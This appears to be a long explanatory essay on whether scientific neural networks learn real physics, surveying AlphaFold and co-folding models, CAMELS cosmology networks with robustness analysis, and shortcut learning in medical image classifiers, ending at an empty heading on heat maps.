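Some proteins switch between two quite different folds, so a true energy function should have a low point for each. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, tested 92 of these proteins with AlphaFold3 and several ways of running AlphaFold2. In more than 280,000 predictions, they found both folds for only 32 proteins, although the training data probably included both folds for most of the 92. They also tested seven proteins outside the training data and succeeded with one.

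The confidence scores were misleading here. With one method, about 30 per cent of all predictions matched neither known fold, but among the highest-ranked predictions the share was nearly 70 per cent. The team also used a version of Roney and Ovchinnikov's method to choose between each protein's two folds. The method chose the more stable fold half the time, which is no better than chance.

The clearest sign of memorisation came from RfaH, a bacterial protein. One end of it forms helices when the protein is inactive, but folds into a flat sheet when produced by itself. Chakravarty and colleagues gave AlphaFold2 the sequence of this end alone, with no related sequences, and all 25 predictions were helical. The network had probably memorised the helical structure during training, because a single sequence contains no evolutionary correlations and the physics of the isolated end favours the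 sheet.

A more direct test is to change the training data. In *AlphaFold2’s training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations*, Schafer and Porter (2024) predicted the structures of eight fold-switching proteins using CFold, a version of AlphaFold2's network trained on fewer structures. They concluded that the training set was responsible for AlphaFold2's successes, though the published version limits this claim to "some" of them.

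These results are compatible with Roney and Ovchinnikov's. Ranking decoys means distinguishing nearly correct structures from wrong ones, whereas a fold switcher has two correct structures whose energies may differ only slightly. A rough energy function could be accurate enough to rank decoys but not to compare those two structures. AlphaFold2 also has no input for temperature, so it cannot predict when Sa1, a designed protein that changes fold with temperature, will switch. One method gave the same fold of Sa1 in 98.8 per cent of predictions, although a later sampling method found the other fold.

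### Destroying the binding site

Newer networks called *co-folding models* predict the structure of a protein together with the molecules that bind to it. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested four of these models: AlphaFold3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. They altered binding sites so that binding should fail, then checked whether the bound molecule's predicted position, or *pose*, changed.

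Their main example was CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged amino acids in the enzyme help to hold it in place. The researchers replaced 11 amino acids at the binding site in three different ways. They also ran physics-based simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay bound:

| Replacement | ATP bound in simulation | Predicted pose |
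|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | Within 0.2 to 2.2 Å of the real one |
| Glycine, which has almost no side chain | 42% | Much the same in all four models |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the site | 0% | Still in the site in two models, shifted but biased towards it in the others |
| Amino acids unlike the originals in size and polarity | 0% | Still in the original site |

The glycine test is fairly weak because ATP can still bind to the protein's backbone. The other two results are clear failures, and several of those predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

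The results were similar for the enzyme MEK1 bound to an inhibitor, a complex that was not in the training data. Three models predicted the right pose and still predicted it after each of the three alterations, while RoseTTAFold All-Atom never predicted it. Masters and colleagues then ran AlphaFold3 on 285 complexes. More than half of the poses it had originally predicted correctly remained after each kind of alteration, and its confidence scores did not reliably distinguish the poses that should have changed.

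Masters and colleagues also altered the bound molecule. Adding methyl groups to glucose blocks the hydrogen bonds that hold it in its enzyme. Chai-1 moved the glucose out of the site after one methyl group, AlphaFold3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom moved it gradually, and Boltz-1 was the slowest to respond. The researchers describe Chai-1's response as expected, but in their simulations glucose with one methyl group stayed bound 81 per cent of the time, and adding a second reduced this to 6 per cent. A model that responds to a change may still not have learned the physics, because it may respond too early.

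In another test, they replaced ATP's negative groups with positive ones, which the binding site should repel. AlphaFold3 and Boltz-1 moved the molecule partly out of the site once it had three positive charges, but the other two models hardly moved it.

Masters and colleagues suggest that these failures occur because a search for relatives of the altered protein probably returns the same sequences and templates as before, so most of the input still describes a working binding site. The experiment therefore shows that these sequences and templates can outweigh the altered amino acids, but it doesn't show that the networks have learned nothing about forces. Structural databases also mainly record molecules that did bind, so networks are trained on few examples of failed binding. Whatever the reason, someone who wants to know whether a mutation will stop a drug from binding gets the wrong answer.

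Later studies found similar problems. According to *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (2026), researchers could change up to 40 per cent of a protein's amino acids, on average, before AlphaFold3 predicted a different fold. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) reports that AlphaFold3 and the newer Boltz-2 have limited accuracy in predicting how single mutations deform a protein, particularly when the effect is large. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (2026), the accuracy of co-folding models depended strongly on how similar a complex was to their training data.

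Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company, said in February 2026 that its new system had more than doubled AlphaFold3's accuracy on a difficult benchmark of unfamiliar complexes. That would be a large improvement in generalisation, but a model could achieve it and still fail tests in which researchers destroy a binding site.

Predictions can also be useful without correct physics if experiments then test them. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (2026) notes that searches for new binding molecules have worked about as well with AlphaFold2 structures as with experimental ones. These searches belong to the context of discovery, in which the network only suggests what to test.

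### How often each shape occurs

A literal energy function would determine how often a protein takes each of its shapes, as well as which is the most stable. Hasyim (2026) checked this for Boltz-2 in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* Boltz-2 generates structures from random noise, so it can give different shapes for the same protein. Some shapes are too rare to find by running the model repeatedly, so Hasyim adapted a method from molecular simulation that steers the noise towards rare shapes and then corrects the probabilities to account for the steering.

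Chignolin, a designed protein of only ten amino acids, is unfolded about 45 per cent of the time in experiments. Boltz-2 produced a shape other than the folded one in 0.0025 per cent of runs, or one in 40,000. At room temperature, the experimental figure corresponds to an energy advantage of about 0.1 kilocalories per mole for the folded shape, and the model's figure corresponds to more than 6.

The results for EF-Tu, a bacterial protein that opens and closes as it works, were more encouraging. Boltz-2 produced a half-open shape that was not in its training data. One force field had an energy minimum at exactly this shape, though a second showed only a change in the slope of the energy. This is good evidence that the network can do more than recall structures, but force fields are approximate, and no experiment has confirmed the half-open shape. Boltz-2 also almost never opened EF-Tu when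 the protein was bound to a molecule called GDP, although the experimental structure of that complex is open.

Hasyim found the same unevenness for bound molecules. In one complex, Boltz-2 predicted the correct pose 74 per cent of the time, even though that pose was very unlike the training examples. In another, every predicted pose was at least 20 Å from the correct one and resembled the training examples more than the correct pose did. Hasyim concludes that the model has learned plausible shapes but gives them the wrong probabilities.

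### Charge and distance inside the networks

None of these tests examines how the networks compute their predictions. In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) changed the internal values of three of the networks: ESMFold, Boltz-1 and OpenFold, a reimplementation of AlphaFold2. They copied the values for a hairpin, two strands joined by a tight turn, into a protein that had a helix in the same place. They also did the reverse. When they copied the values in every block, the copied shape appeared in about 40 per cent of cases. When they changed one block at a time, the values for single amino acids had the most effect in early blocks, and those for pairs of amino acids in later ones.

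They then investigated what these values represent. They subtracted the average values for negatively charged amino acids from those for positively charged ones to get a "charge direction". When they added this direction to the values for one of two neighbouring helices and subtracted it from the values for the other, without changing the protein's sequence, all three networks produced hairpins. When they gave both strands of an existing hairpin the same charge, the strands moved about 10 Å apart. In later blocks, a linear probe could recover the distance between two amino acids with an R² of about 0.9, and changing the values to reduce that distance also produced hairpins.

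Other researchers have found geometric information in the same part of these networks. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) classifies 91 per cent of the information in ESMFold's pair values as geometric.

Lu and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence than the linear probes of the orbit networks, because changing the quantity changed the prediction in the expected direction. The networks evidently use something that behaves like charge. But opposite charges often lie close together in known protein structures, so a network could have learned this statistical pattern without learning how the force depends on distance or on the surrounding water. Many of the altered structures may also be unstable in reality. Lu and colleagues propose comparing the effects of such interventions with experiments on proteins that change shape with acidity, such as the influenza protein haemagglutinin.

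## Simulated galaxies and the assumptions behind training data

The protein networks learned from structures that experimenters had measured. Cosmologists who want a network to estimate the basic properties of the Universe have no comparable data, because there is only one Universe and they are still trying to find out its properties. They therefore train networks on simulated universes, whose properties they choose. But no computer can simulate thousands of universes star by star, so modellers have to simplify the physics, and different simplifications produce different galaxies.

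### Thousands of small universes

Much of this work concerns two numbers. The matter density, Ω_m, is the share of the Universe's energy that is in matter, about 0.3. The clustering amplitude, σ₈, describes how unevenly matter is spread over regions about 40 million light years in radius. Genel, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Universe with the 2nd Generation of CAMELS*, explain that astronomers have measured both to within a few per cent, using scales so large that galaxy formation has little effect. Smaller scales should contain more information, but exploding stars and black holes push gas around at those scales, and only simulations can track the effects.

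The CAMELS project (Cosmology and Astrophysics with MachinE Learning Simulations) has run thousands of such simulations since 2021. A typical one follows a cube about 120 million light years across, in which each piece of gas has the mass of about 19 million Suns. Individual stars are too small to appear, so modellers add *subgrid physics*, a set of rules for processes below the simulation's resolution. In the IllustrisTNG rules, for example, gas above a certain density turns into stars at random, at an average rate that rises with density. New stars drive winds out of the galaxy. The program also places black holes at the centres of galaxies, where they grow and release energy into the surrounding gas. Modellers tune these rules until the simulated galaxies roughly match observed ones.

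Different sets of rules can pass that test. *The CAMELS project* (Ni, Genel and colleagues, 2023) describes a set called ASTRID, in which a galaxy's wind today blows at 3.7 times the spread in the speeds of the nearby dark matter. In IllustrisTNG the factor is 7.4, so the wind is twice as fast for the same spread. In a third set, SIMBA, small galaxies have no black holes.

CAMELS has a *suite* of simulations for each set of rules. The main part of each suite is 1,000 runs with different matter densities (from 0.1 to 0.5), clustering amplitudes (from 0.6 to 1.0) and strengths of *feedback*, the effect of stars and black holes on gas. Another 27 runs start from the same 27 initial states in every suite, so researchers can compare how the same universe develops under different rules. The large-scale pattern of galaxies is much the same, but the numbers of small galaxies and black holes differ.

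### The matter density from one galaxy

Villaescusa-Navarro, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Cosmology with one galaxy?*, asked whether the matter density of a universe could be estimated from a single galaxy. They described each simulated galaxy by up to 17 properties, such as its mass in stars, its size and how fast it forms stars. They trained a network on galaxies from 850 IllustrisTNG simulations and tested it on galaxies from 50 others. The network estimated the matter density with a precision of about 10 per cent, for both large and small galaxies, but it could not estimate the clustering amplitude.

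The team removed properties one at a time and retrained the model to find out which ones mattered. They used decision trees for this because retraining the network so often would have taken too much computation. The most important properties were the mass in stars and the maximum speed at which matter orbits in the galaxy. Five properties gave an error only 17 per cent larger than all 17 did. The team also tried SHAP, a popular post-hoc method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. A network with SHAP's top five properties had an error 47 per cent larger than the full network's, compared with 27 per cent for the five found by retraining. The researchers think SHAP failed because many of the properties are strongly correlated.

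They also proposed a physical explanation. In a universe with more matter, a galaxy with a given stellar mass should have more dark matter around it, and the extra gravity makes everything orbit faster. Feedback blurs this relation by changing the stellar mass, so the network might be using the other properties to correct for feedback. The team tested this by giving a network the two main properties and the true feedback strengths. This network's error was 91 per cent larger than the full network's, so the explanation is at best incomplete.

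The network could have learned to recognise the share of matter that is ordinary instead of the total matter density, Ω_m, a possibility the researchers mention. Every simulation had the same density of ordinary matter, 0.049, so ordinary matter made up 49 per cent of all matter when Ω_m was 0.1 and about 10 per cent when it was 0.5. The share and the total density changed together, as greenhouse gases and aerosols did in the climate record, so the data could not separate their effects.

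The network failed on SIMBA galaxies, and one trained on SIMBA failed on IllustrisTNG galaxies. Reducing the inputs to three important properties did not help. When the researchers plotted the galaxies by these properties, the two suites showed similar trends with matter density but occupied different regions. Real galaxies come from neither suite, so the 10 per cent figure is weak evidence of how well the method would work on them.

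### Maps of total matter

A network that read maps did much better. Villaescusa-Navarro, Genel and colleagues (2021), in *Robust marginalization of baryonic effects for cosmological inference at the field level*, used maps of all the matter in a thin slice of a simulation, including dark matter, gas, stars and black holes. They trained one network on each suite and tested both networks on both suites:

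| Trained on | Tested on | Average error in Ω_m | Average error in σ₈ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IllustrisTNG | IllustrisTNG | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| IllustrisTNG | SIMBA | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| SIMBA | SIMBA | 4.5% | 2.7% |
| SIMBA | IllustrisTNG | 4.3% | 2.7% |

Changing the rules made almost no difference to the network's performance. A second network, trained on simulations that contained only gravity, failed on maps from the full simulations, so feedback does affect the total matter enough to cause errors. The original network failed on the gravity-only maps, which it should have handled if it had ignored the small scales that feedback disturbs. Blurring the maps before training also made the estimates less certain, so the network was using fine detail. It seemed to have learned to extract the two numbers in spite of feedback.

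Two years later, Ni and colleagues tried the IllustrisTNG network on ASTRID maps. It still got the matter density right, but its estimates of the clustering amplitude were biased, as they similarly were on maps from Magneticum, a simulation outside these three suites. The ASTRID result was surprising because ASTRID's maps look more like IllustrisTNG's than SIMBA's do. Ni and colleagues suspect that the network relied on some complicated feature, possibly a numerical one, that IllustrisTNG and SIMBA happen to share, but they did not identify it.

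### Independent lies

*Robustness analysis* means checking a result against several models. Richard Levins, who recommended it, summed up the idea in 1966 with the phrase "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Every model in ecology makes false assumptions, but a result that holds when those assumptions change probably comes from what the models share and not from one of the false assumptions.

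Michael Weisberg later turned this idea into a procedure, which he illustrated with predators and prey. In the simplest model, the numbers of prey (N) and predators (P) change as follows:

dN/dt = rN − cNP

dP/dt = ecNP − mP

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, c is how often predators catch prey, and e is how efficiently they turn prey into offspring. Both populations are steady when the number of predators is P = r/c and the number of prey is N = m/(ec). Suppose r is 1 and m is 0.5, and a farmer sprays a pesticide that kills both species, lowering r to 0.8 and raising m to 0.7. The predators fall by 20 per cent but the prey rise by 40 per cent, so spraying makes the problem worse if the prey are the pest.

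In Weisberg's procedure, the modeller first checks whether other models give this result. It still holds, for example, if crowding also limits the prey's growth. The modeller then looks for the structure that the models share, which here is that more prey means more predators, while more predators means fewer prey. This supports a conditional claim that, other things being equal, if two species are related in this way, a general pesticide helps the prey. Finally, the modeller changes the assumptions further to see when the conditional fails. Only observation can show whether a particular field contains two such species.

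Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement between models need not be evidence about the world. If we knew that one of the models was true, anything they all implied would also be true. But usually every model is false, and they may agree because they share a mistake. Orzack and Sober also asked what makes models independent, given that people usually build them from the same ideas. Levins replied that varying the assumptions was meant to separate the consequences of a common biological core from those of the simplifications around it.

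The map network's clustering amplitude illustrates what worried Orzack and Sober. Two suites with different equations for gas and different subgrid rules agreed, but the agreement apparently depended on something they shared by accident. The suites are also less independent than they look. Nagamine, Oku and colleagues (2026) point out in *The CAMELS-CROCODILE Simulation Suite* that IllustrisTNG, SIMBA and ASTRID all tie the strength of winds to properties of the whole galaxy or its surroundings, and that modellers tuned all three to match similar observations.

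Predictions of the matter density have passed more of these tests, but researchers have not carried out Weisberg's second step for the map network. They know that it works on three suites, but not which shared structure makes it work. That structure must include something about how gas responds, because the network that learned from gravity alone failed on the full maps. Gravity is an obvious candidate for another part of it, since every suite includes gravity.

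A dispute about how fast the real Universe is expanding raises the same question. By 2019, astronomers using pulsating stars and supernovae had measured a rate of 74.0 kilometres per second per megaparsec, while the afterglow of the Big Bang implied 67.4. Three newer methods then gave 73.3, 73.3 and 73.9, and many cosmologists concluded that no hidden error could explain the gap. Gueguen (2022) argues in *A Crack in the Track of the Hubble Constant* that this conclusion was premature, because scientists have to search each method for unknown errors before they can treat agreement between methods as evidence. One of the newer methods, for instance, uses a different kind of star but still builds up distances step by step from nearby galaxies, so errors in the early steps can carry over to the result.

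### Training on several sets of rules

Researchers have tried to make networks more robust by training them on more than one suite. Ni and colleagues did this with maps of gas temperature, which depend heavily on feedback. Networks trained on IllustrisTNG or SIMBA alone failed on the other suite, but a network trained on both worked on both. It also did better than either single-suite network on a third suite, ASTRID, so it had apparently not just learned to recognise which suite a map came from. Its predictions of the clustering amplitude on ASTRID were still poor.

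*Simulation-based inference from the Lyman-alpha forest 1D power spectrum with CAMELS* (2026) reports a similar success with the pattern of light absorbed by hydrogen between galaxies. Training a network on both the IllustrisTNG and SIMBA simulation suites removed the bias that appeared when a network trained on one was tested on the other. But testing on the suites used for training can't show how well the network would do on a third.

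A more elaborate method, MIEST, trains a network on several suites and keeps only the features of hydrogen maps that the suites share. *Towards Robustness Across Cosmological Simulation Models TNG, SIMBA, ASTRID, and EAGLE* (2025) presents it. *Domain adaptation* is a broader name for techniques that help a network work on data from a different source than it was trained on. According to *Scaling and Cross-Simulation Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for Cosmic-Web Classification* (2026), it has improved estimates of the matter density when researchers move a network between IllustrisTNG and SIMBA. These methods automate something like Weisberg's search for a shared core, so Orzack and Sober's objection applies to them too. If all the training suites share a mistake, the network will keep it as a common feature.

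Training on a single suite with more varied galaxies can also help. In *Learning cosmology and clustering with cosmic graphs*, Villanueva-Domingo and Villaescusa-Navarro (2022) used a *graph network*, which links each galaxy to its neighbours and passes information along the links. It estimated the matter density to within 12 or 13 per cent from the positions of about 1,000 galaxies, but was less accurate on simulations with other subgrid rules. According to *Galaxy Phase-Space and Field-Level Cosmology* (2025), a later graph network, trained on ASTRID with galaxy velocities as well as positions, worked across five sets of subgrid rules. ASTRID simulations contain from about 30 to 5,000 galaxies each, a much wider range than in the other early suites, and the researchers thought this was the main reason for the network's success.

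Baldwin, Genel and Villaescusa-Navarro obtained similar results in *Inductive Biases in Field-Level Cosmological Inference from Galaxy Catalogs* (2026). Their ASTRID-trained graph network had an average error of about 10 per cent on ASTRID and 10 to 17 per cent on other suites, whereas always guessing the average matter density gives an error of about 45 per cent. They have a physical reason to expect velocities to carry over between suites. Galaxies fall towards dense regions, and where the density varies only slightly, their speed is proportional to a growth rate of about Ω_m^0.55. This rate is 0.28 for a matter density of 0.1 and 0.52 for 0.3, so galaxies near an equally pronounced clump move almost twice as fast in the denser universe. The exact relation fails inside crowded regions, but gravity still drives the motion there, whatever rules a simulation uses for stars and black holes.

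This is closer to what Weisberg asks for, because it identifies a shared structure that also exists in the real Universe. It supports using velocities, though it doesn't show that the network uses them the way the theory describes. The simulated velocities were exact, while astronomers have to infer real ones from uncertain distances.

### More galaxies than in the training data

Nagamine and colleagues built CROCODILE, a newer suite of simulations, to be less like the others. Its rules for exploding stars depend on the gas immediately around each star and come from detailed simulations of the hot bubbles these explosions create. The team took a graph network that Genel and colleagues had trained on IllustrisTNG and applied it to 201 CROCODILE simulations without changing its weights.

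The typical error in the matter density rose from 0.035 to 0.132, and the error in the clustering amplitude from 0.093 to 0.124. Always guessing the average would have done about as well. The network's uncertainty estimates did not increase to match. The squared error divided by the squared uncertainty should average about 1, but it averaged 30 for the matter density and 25 for the clustering amplitude, even with the few worst cases excluded. On real observations, where nobody knows the true values, users would have had no warning. Baldwin and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in a network that used only velocities. Its stated range should have contained the true matter density 68 per cent of the time, but did so 66 per cent of the time on ASTRID and 49 per cent on an IllustrisTNG set.

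Nagamine and colleagues found that most of the error in matter density came from the number of galaxies rather than from CROCODILE's unfamiliar physics. In 46 of the simulations there were more galaxies than in any training example, and without those 46 the error fell to 0.053. Once the researchers accounted for the number of galaxies, the strength of stellar feedback no longer helped to predict where the network would go wrong. However, the network remained badly overconfident about the clustering amplitude even in simulations with a familiar number of galaxies.

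A controlled experiment showed how the number of galaxies affects the network's estimates. CROCODILE has a bookkeeping setting for how many star particles the program can make from one gas particle. Raising it from 1 to 4, with the same starting state and cosmic parameters, increased the number of galaxies from about 5,100 to 9,200, possibly because explosions then release their energy in smaller packets that disturb the gas less. The network's estimate of the matter density fell from 0.34 to 0.31, and its estimate of the clustering amplitude rose from 0.74 to 0.89.

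### When an answer should change

Sensitivity to an ingredient can be correct. Removing the attraction from van der Waals's equation changes the pressure, as it should, because a gas without attraction would have a different pressure. The co-folding models were not sensitive enough when they left ATP in a binding site that no longer existed. The one-galaxy networks also failed when researchers trained them on galaxies from one period of cosmic history and tested them on another. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues took this to mean that the relation between a galaxy's properties and the matter density changes over time. If so, a network that applied the same relation at every date would be wrong at most of them.

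No one can tell whether a network's response is correct by looking at the network alone. Raising the estimate of σ₈ is correct if a universe has more galaxies because its matter is more clustered, but it is an error if the universe has more because someone changed the number of star particles. Nagamine and colleagues could tell the difference because they had changed the setting themselves. An estimate should not depend on that setting or on the random seed of a training run, because neither has a counterpart in nature.

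Feedback is harder to judge because it is real but its strength is uncertain. Compared with gravity alone, the standard IllustrisTNG rules weaken the clustering of matter on small scales by up to 27 per cent, while CROCODILE's rules weaken it by only a few per cent. In earlier simulations, clustering was weaker when massive groups of galaxies lost more gas, so measuring the gas around real groups could help show which rules are more accurate. If those measurements ruled out CROCODILE's weak feedback, the network's failures on CROCODILE's most crowded simulations would matter much less, because weak feedback is part of the reason many of those simulations have so many galaxies.

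## Medical images and classifiers whose cues are unknown

Several medical classifiers with excellent test scores have turned out to depend on things that should not affect a diagnosis, such as the camera, the hospital or the label in the corner of an X-ray. Others succeed at tasks that doctors cannot do, and nobody has fully worked out how. Philosophers disagree about whether opacity is what stops people from learning about disease from these networks. Computer scientists have found that popular methods for showing which parts of an image a network uses can be badly misleading.

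### Skin lesions from 2017 to 2026

In 2017, Andre Esteva and colleagues at Stanford trained a network to classify photographs of skin lesions. The review *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (2024) lists 129,450 images in their dataset and 21 dermatologists in the comparison. When sorting lesions into three broad classes, the network was right 72.1 per cent of the time and the dermatologists 65.8 per cent. With nine classes, the figures were 55.4 and 54.2 per cent. *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* (2019) pointed out that outsiders could not check these results because the team had not released its data.

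In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five such classifiers, including a reconstruction of the Stanford network and two smartphone apps, to find the cues they use. For each classifier, they trained other networks to alter a photograph slightly, producing one version that the classifier scored as benign and one that it scored as malignant. Two dermatologists then compared thousands of these pairs, without knowing which version was which, and wrote down the differences.

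The most common difference was the darkness of the lesion, which dermatologists also consider. But the classifiers also responded to the hair, texture and pinkness of the surrounding skin. DeGrave and colleagues tested the effect of pinkness directly by shifting the colours of 20,260 images. Pinker images got more benign scores from the reconstructed Stanford network and more malignant scores from one of the apps. An image's tint depends partly on lighting and camera settings, so photos of the same mole from two phones could get different diagnoses.

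Darker surrounding skin shifted the scores towards malignant, most noticeably in a classifier trained only on images of light skin. The altered images could not show whether the cause was skin tone or lighting. None of the five classifiers did well on 282 images from a source none of them had trained on.

Newer models are better, though their advantage over doctors depends on the question. McNulty (2026), in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, reports on a French-led study of 652 physicians and three AI systems, which used 1,117 cases and deliberately included rare tumours. The table gives the share of lesions assigned to the right one of nine categories:

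| Reader | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dermatologists with over 10 years' experience | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, images only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with clinical photographs and patient details | 66.3% |
| Dermatologists with under 1 year's experience | 59.1% |
| An older type of network | 56.7% |

When the task was only to judge whether a lesion was malignant, the image-only version of PanDerm had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.65 for the physicians. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of cancers caught and the share of benign lesions correctly identified as benign. PanDerm correctly identified 94 per cent of the benign lesions, which implies that it caught only about 70 per cent of the cancers. The most experienced doctors missed the fewest cancers.

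Extra information about the patient made PanDerm less accurate, although it helps doctors. The researchers suspect a distribution shift, because the clinical photographs in the test were taken from further away than the photographs in the training data. They also found that many of the cancers PanDerm missed were on the hands and feet, sites that may be rare in public training data.

### Sex and race in images

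In these cases, doctors knew what a classifier should look for. But in 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a network could identify a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors had not known was possible. The team trained its networks on data from 284,335 patients. The AUC for sex was 0.97, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

In 2022, Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported that neural networks could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists cannot do. The networks reached AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99, even on data from other sources. The researchers tested some obvious explanations, but predicting race from body mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and predicting it from the pattern of diseases gave 0.61. The networks still worked when the researchers filtered out either the fine detail or the broad shapes, even on some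 images that a person could no longer recognise as X-rays. In 2024, William Lotter traced part of the effect, but not all, to differences in how hospitals take and process the images.

These networks are reliable at the task, but researchers do not know which properties of the image carry the information. Until they do, they cannot easily tell whether a network trained to find disease is also using race, which could make it less accurate for some groups of patients.

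### Marks of the hospital

A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no stable connection with the disease. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two institutions. Pneumonia appeared in about 34 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and about 1 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health. The network's AUC was 0.93 on new images from these two institutions, but 0.82 on images from a third institution.

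Recognising the hospital would have greatly helped a model predict pneumonia. Suppose each of two hospitals supplies 1,000 X-rays, of which 340 show pneumonia at the first and 12 at the second. A model that ignores the lungs and scores every image from the first hospital higher would give the higher score to 97 per cent of the pneumonia cases and 40 per cent of the other images, for an AUC of 0.78. Zech and colleagues found that a network could identify the source of an image more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

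They also tested this explanation by changing the training data. When they selected images so that pneumonia was equally common at both institutions, the network did about as well at the third hospital as at the first two. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one as at the other, the network scored higher on images from those two institutions but not on images from the third, so the extra accuracy apparently came from the shortcut.

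In 2021, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee found the same problem in networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. According to Oh and Jin, the positive and negative images came from different sources, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the diagnosis. Heat maps highlighted the edges of the images and the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. Swapping these markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. At new hospitals, the networks' performance fell by about half.

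### Sullivan's case against blaming opacity

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that *link uncertainty* is a greater obstacle than opacity to learning about disease from these classifiers. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is used to study.

She starts with a simple model of segregation by the economist Thomas Schelling. Two kinds of coin sit on a board, and a coin moves if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind. After enough moves, the board is segregated. The rules are completely transparent, but at first the model showed only how segregation could arise. Years later, surveys provided limited evidence that people's preferences about their neighbours do affect where they live. The model then became part of an explanation of real segregation, although nobody had learned anything new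 about how the model worked.

Sullivan also argues that not knowing how a computation works is often harmless. A climate program that has to calculate 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 can do so in several ways, and a climate scientist does not need to know which one the programmer chose.

To separate link uncertainty from opacity, she compares three networks that she considers equally opaque:

- The Stanford network classifies skin lesions. Doctors already have extensive evidence that the appearance of a mole is related to cancer, so link uncertainty is low.
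- Deep Patient predicts many diseases from medical records. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. It may therefore rely partly on which tests doctors order, rather than on how disease develops.
- A network by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski predicted sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. They took its success as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But the network also responded to grooming and to how people pose for such photographs, and other evidence counts against the theory, so link uncertainty is very high.

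In her view, people can learn most from the first network and least from the third, and opacity cannot explain the difference.

The audit of skin classifiers complicates the first of these cases. Medical research links melanoma to features of the lesion, such as irregular pigment, but not to a pink tint across the whole photograph. The evidence supports only some of the cues that the reconstructed Stanford network used, and nobody could tell which ones without studying the network. Sullivan accepts that scientists need a general idea of what a model responds to, and she thinks heat maps can provide it. DeGrave and colleagues doubt that heat maps would have revealed most of the cues they found, because a tint has no particular location and features of a lesion can overlap.

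Still, the auditors changed photographs and observed the outputs without having to decipher any weights. That supports her claim that people can learn what they need without understanding every step of the computation, but the audit required much more knowledge of the model than she suggests.

### What explanatory understanding requires

The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart object to the comparison with the climate program. A programmer whose code multiplies the numbers from 1 to 7 knows exactly what the answer should be for any other input. Nobody can write down a complete rule for recognising handwritten digits. Even if every pixel is black or white, there are about 10²³⁶ possible pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, and people have labelled only a tiny fraction of them. Users of a digit classifier therefore don't know the complete rule it should follow, or the one it actually follows.

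Critics also object that scientists do not fully understand why deep networks generalise. A network can memorise all its training images even when researchers shuffle the labels at random, although it is then useless on new images. Since the same network could have memorised the correctly labelled images, its size and flexibility do not explain why it learned patterns that hold for new ones. A network may succeed for the wrong reasons, and anyone who does not know why it succeeds cannot safely use it to explain anything.

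In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues discussed a set of models that predicted whether patients with pneumonia would die. One model had learned that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals gave them more intensive care. The researchers noticed the problem because that model consisted of readable rules. A neural network trained on the same data could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

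This could be called a case of link uncertainty, since the fault lies in how the model relates to patients. Räz and Beisbart answer that finding out which features a network combines, and how, is also a way of understanding the network. If so, the same work often reduces both link uncertainty and opacity. This seems right for the skin classifiers, where one set of experiments did both.

Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), sets out what a person needs in order to understand why something is the case:

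- They have an explanation, which contains something like a law, a cause or a mechanism and leaves out irrelevant information.
- The explanation is correct, at least in its central points.
- They accept it.
- They can use it to draw conclusions, for example about what would happen if conditions were slightly different.
- They have good reasons for accepting it.

Beisbart applies these conditions to a scientist who has trained an ordinary network and obtained a correct prediction. The network's output follows from two premises: a description of the input and the assumption that the world behaves according to the network's function. This assumption may be true, but it is not a recognisable law, cause or mechanism, and the scientist doesn't know whether it breaks down into assumptions that are. A computer simulation of a fluid can be just as hard to follow, but its programmers know that it contains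 the equations of fluid flow because they put them there.

The scientist may still have good reason to believe that the network contains an explanation. Beisbart compares this to trusting that Berta knows where the party is, which may be justified but won't get you there. Running the network on altered inputs doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the scientist can then work out what would happen but can't say why.

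Low link uncertainty is therefore not enough, because strong evidence that a model tracks a correlation does not make the correlation an explanation. Cancer changes the appearance of a mole, for example, so a skin lesion classifier infers a cause from its effect, as someone might infer a flagpole's height from its shadow. Even a perfect classifier that used only medically accepted cues would not explain why the lesion had become malignant. It could help explain why a doctor ordered a biopsy, which is one of the uses Sullivan has in mind.

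Beisbart accepts that networks contribute to understanding in weaker ways. They can reveal connections, and scientists can run them many times to look for partial causes. In one climate study, a learned model reproduced global warming only when its inputs included human influences. But this method works only if changing one input leaves the other causes unaffected. Scientists usually need to know a good deal about the explanation already to be sure of that.

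### Heat maps and Shapley values

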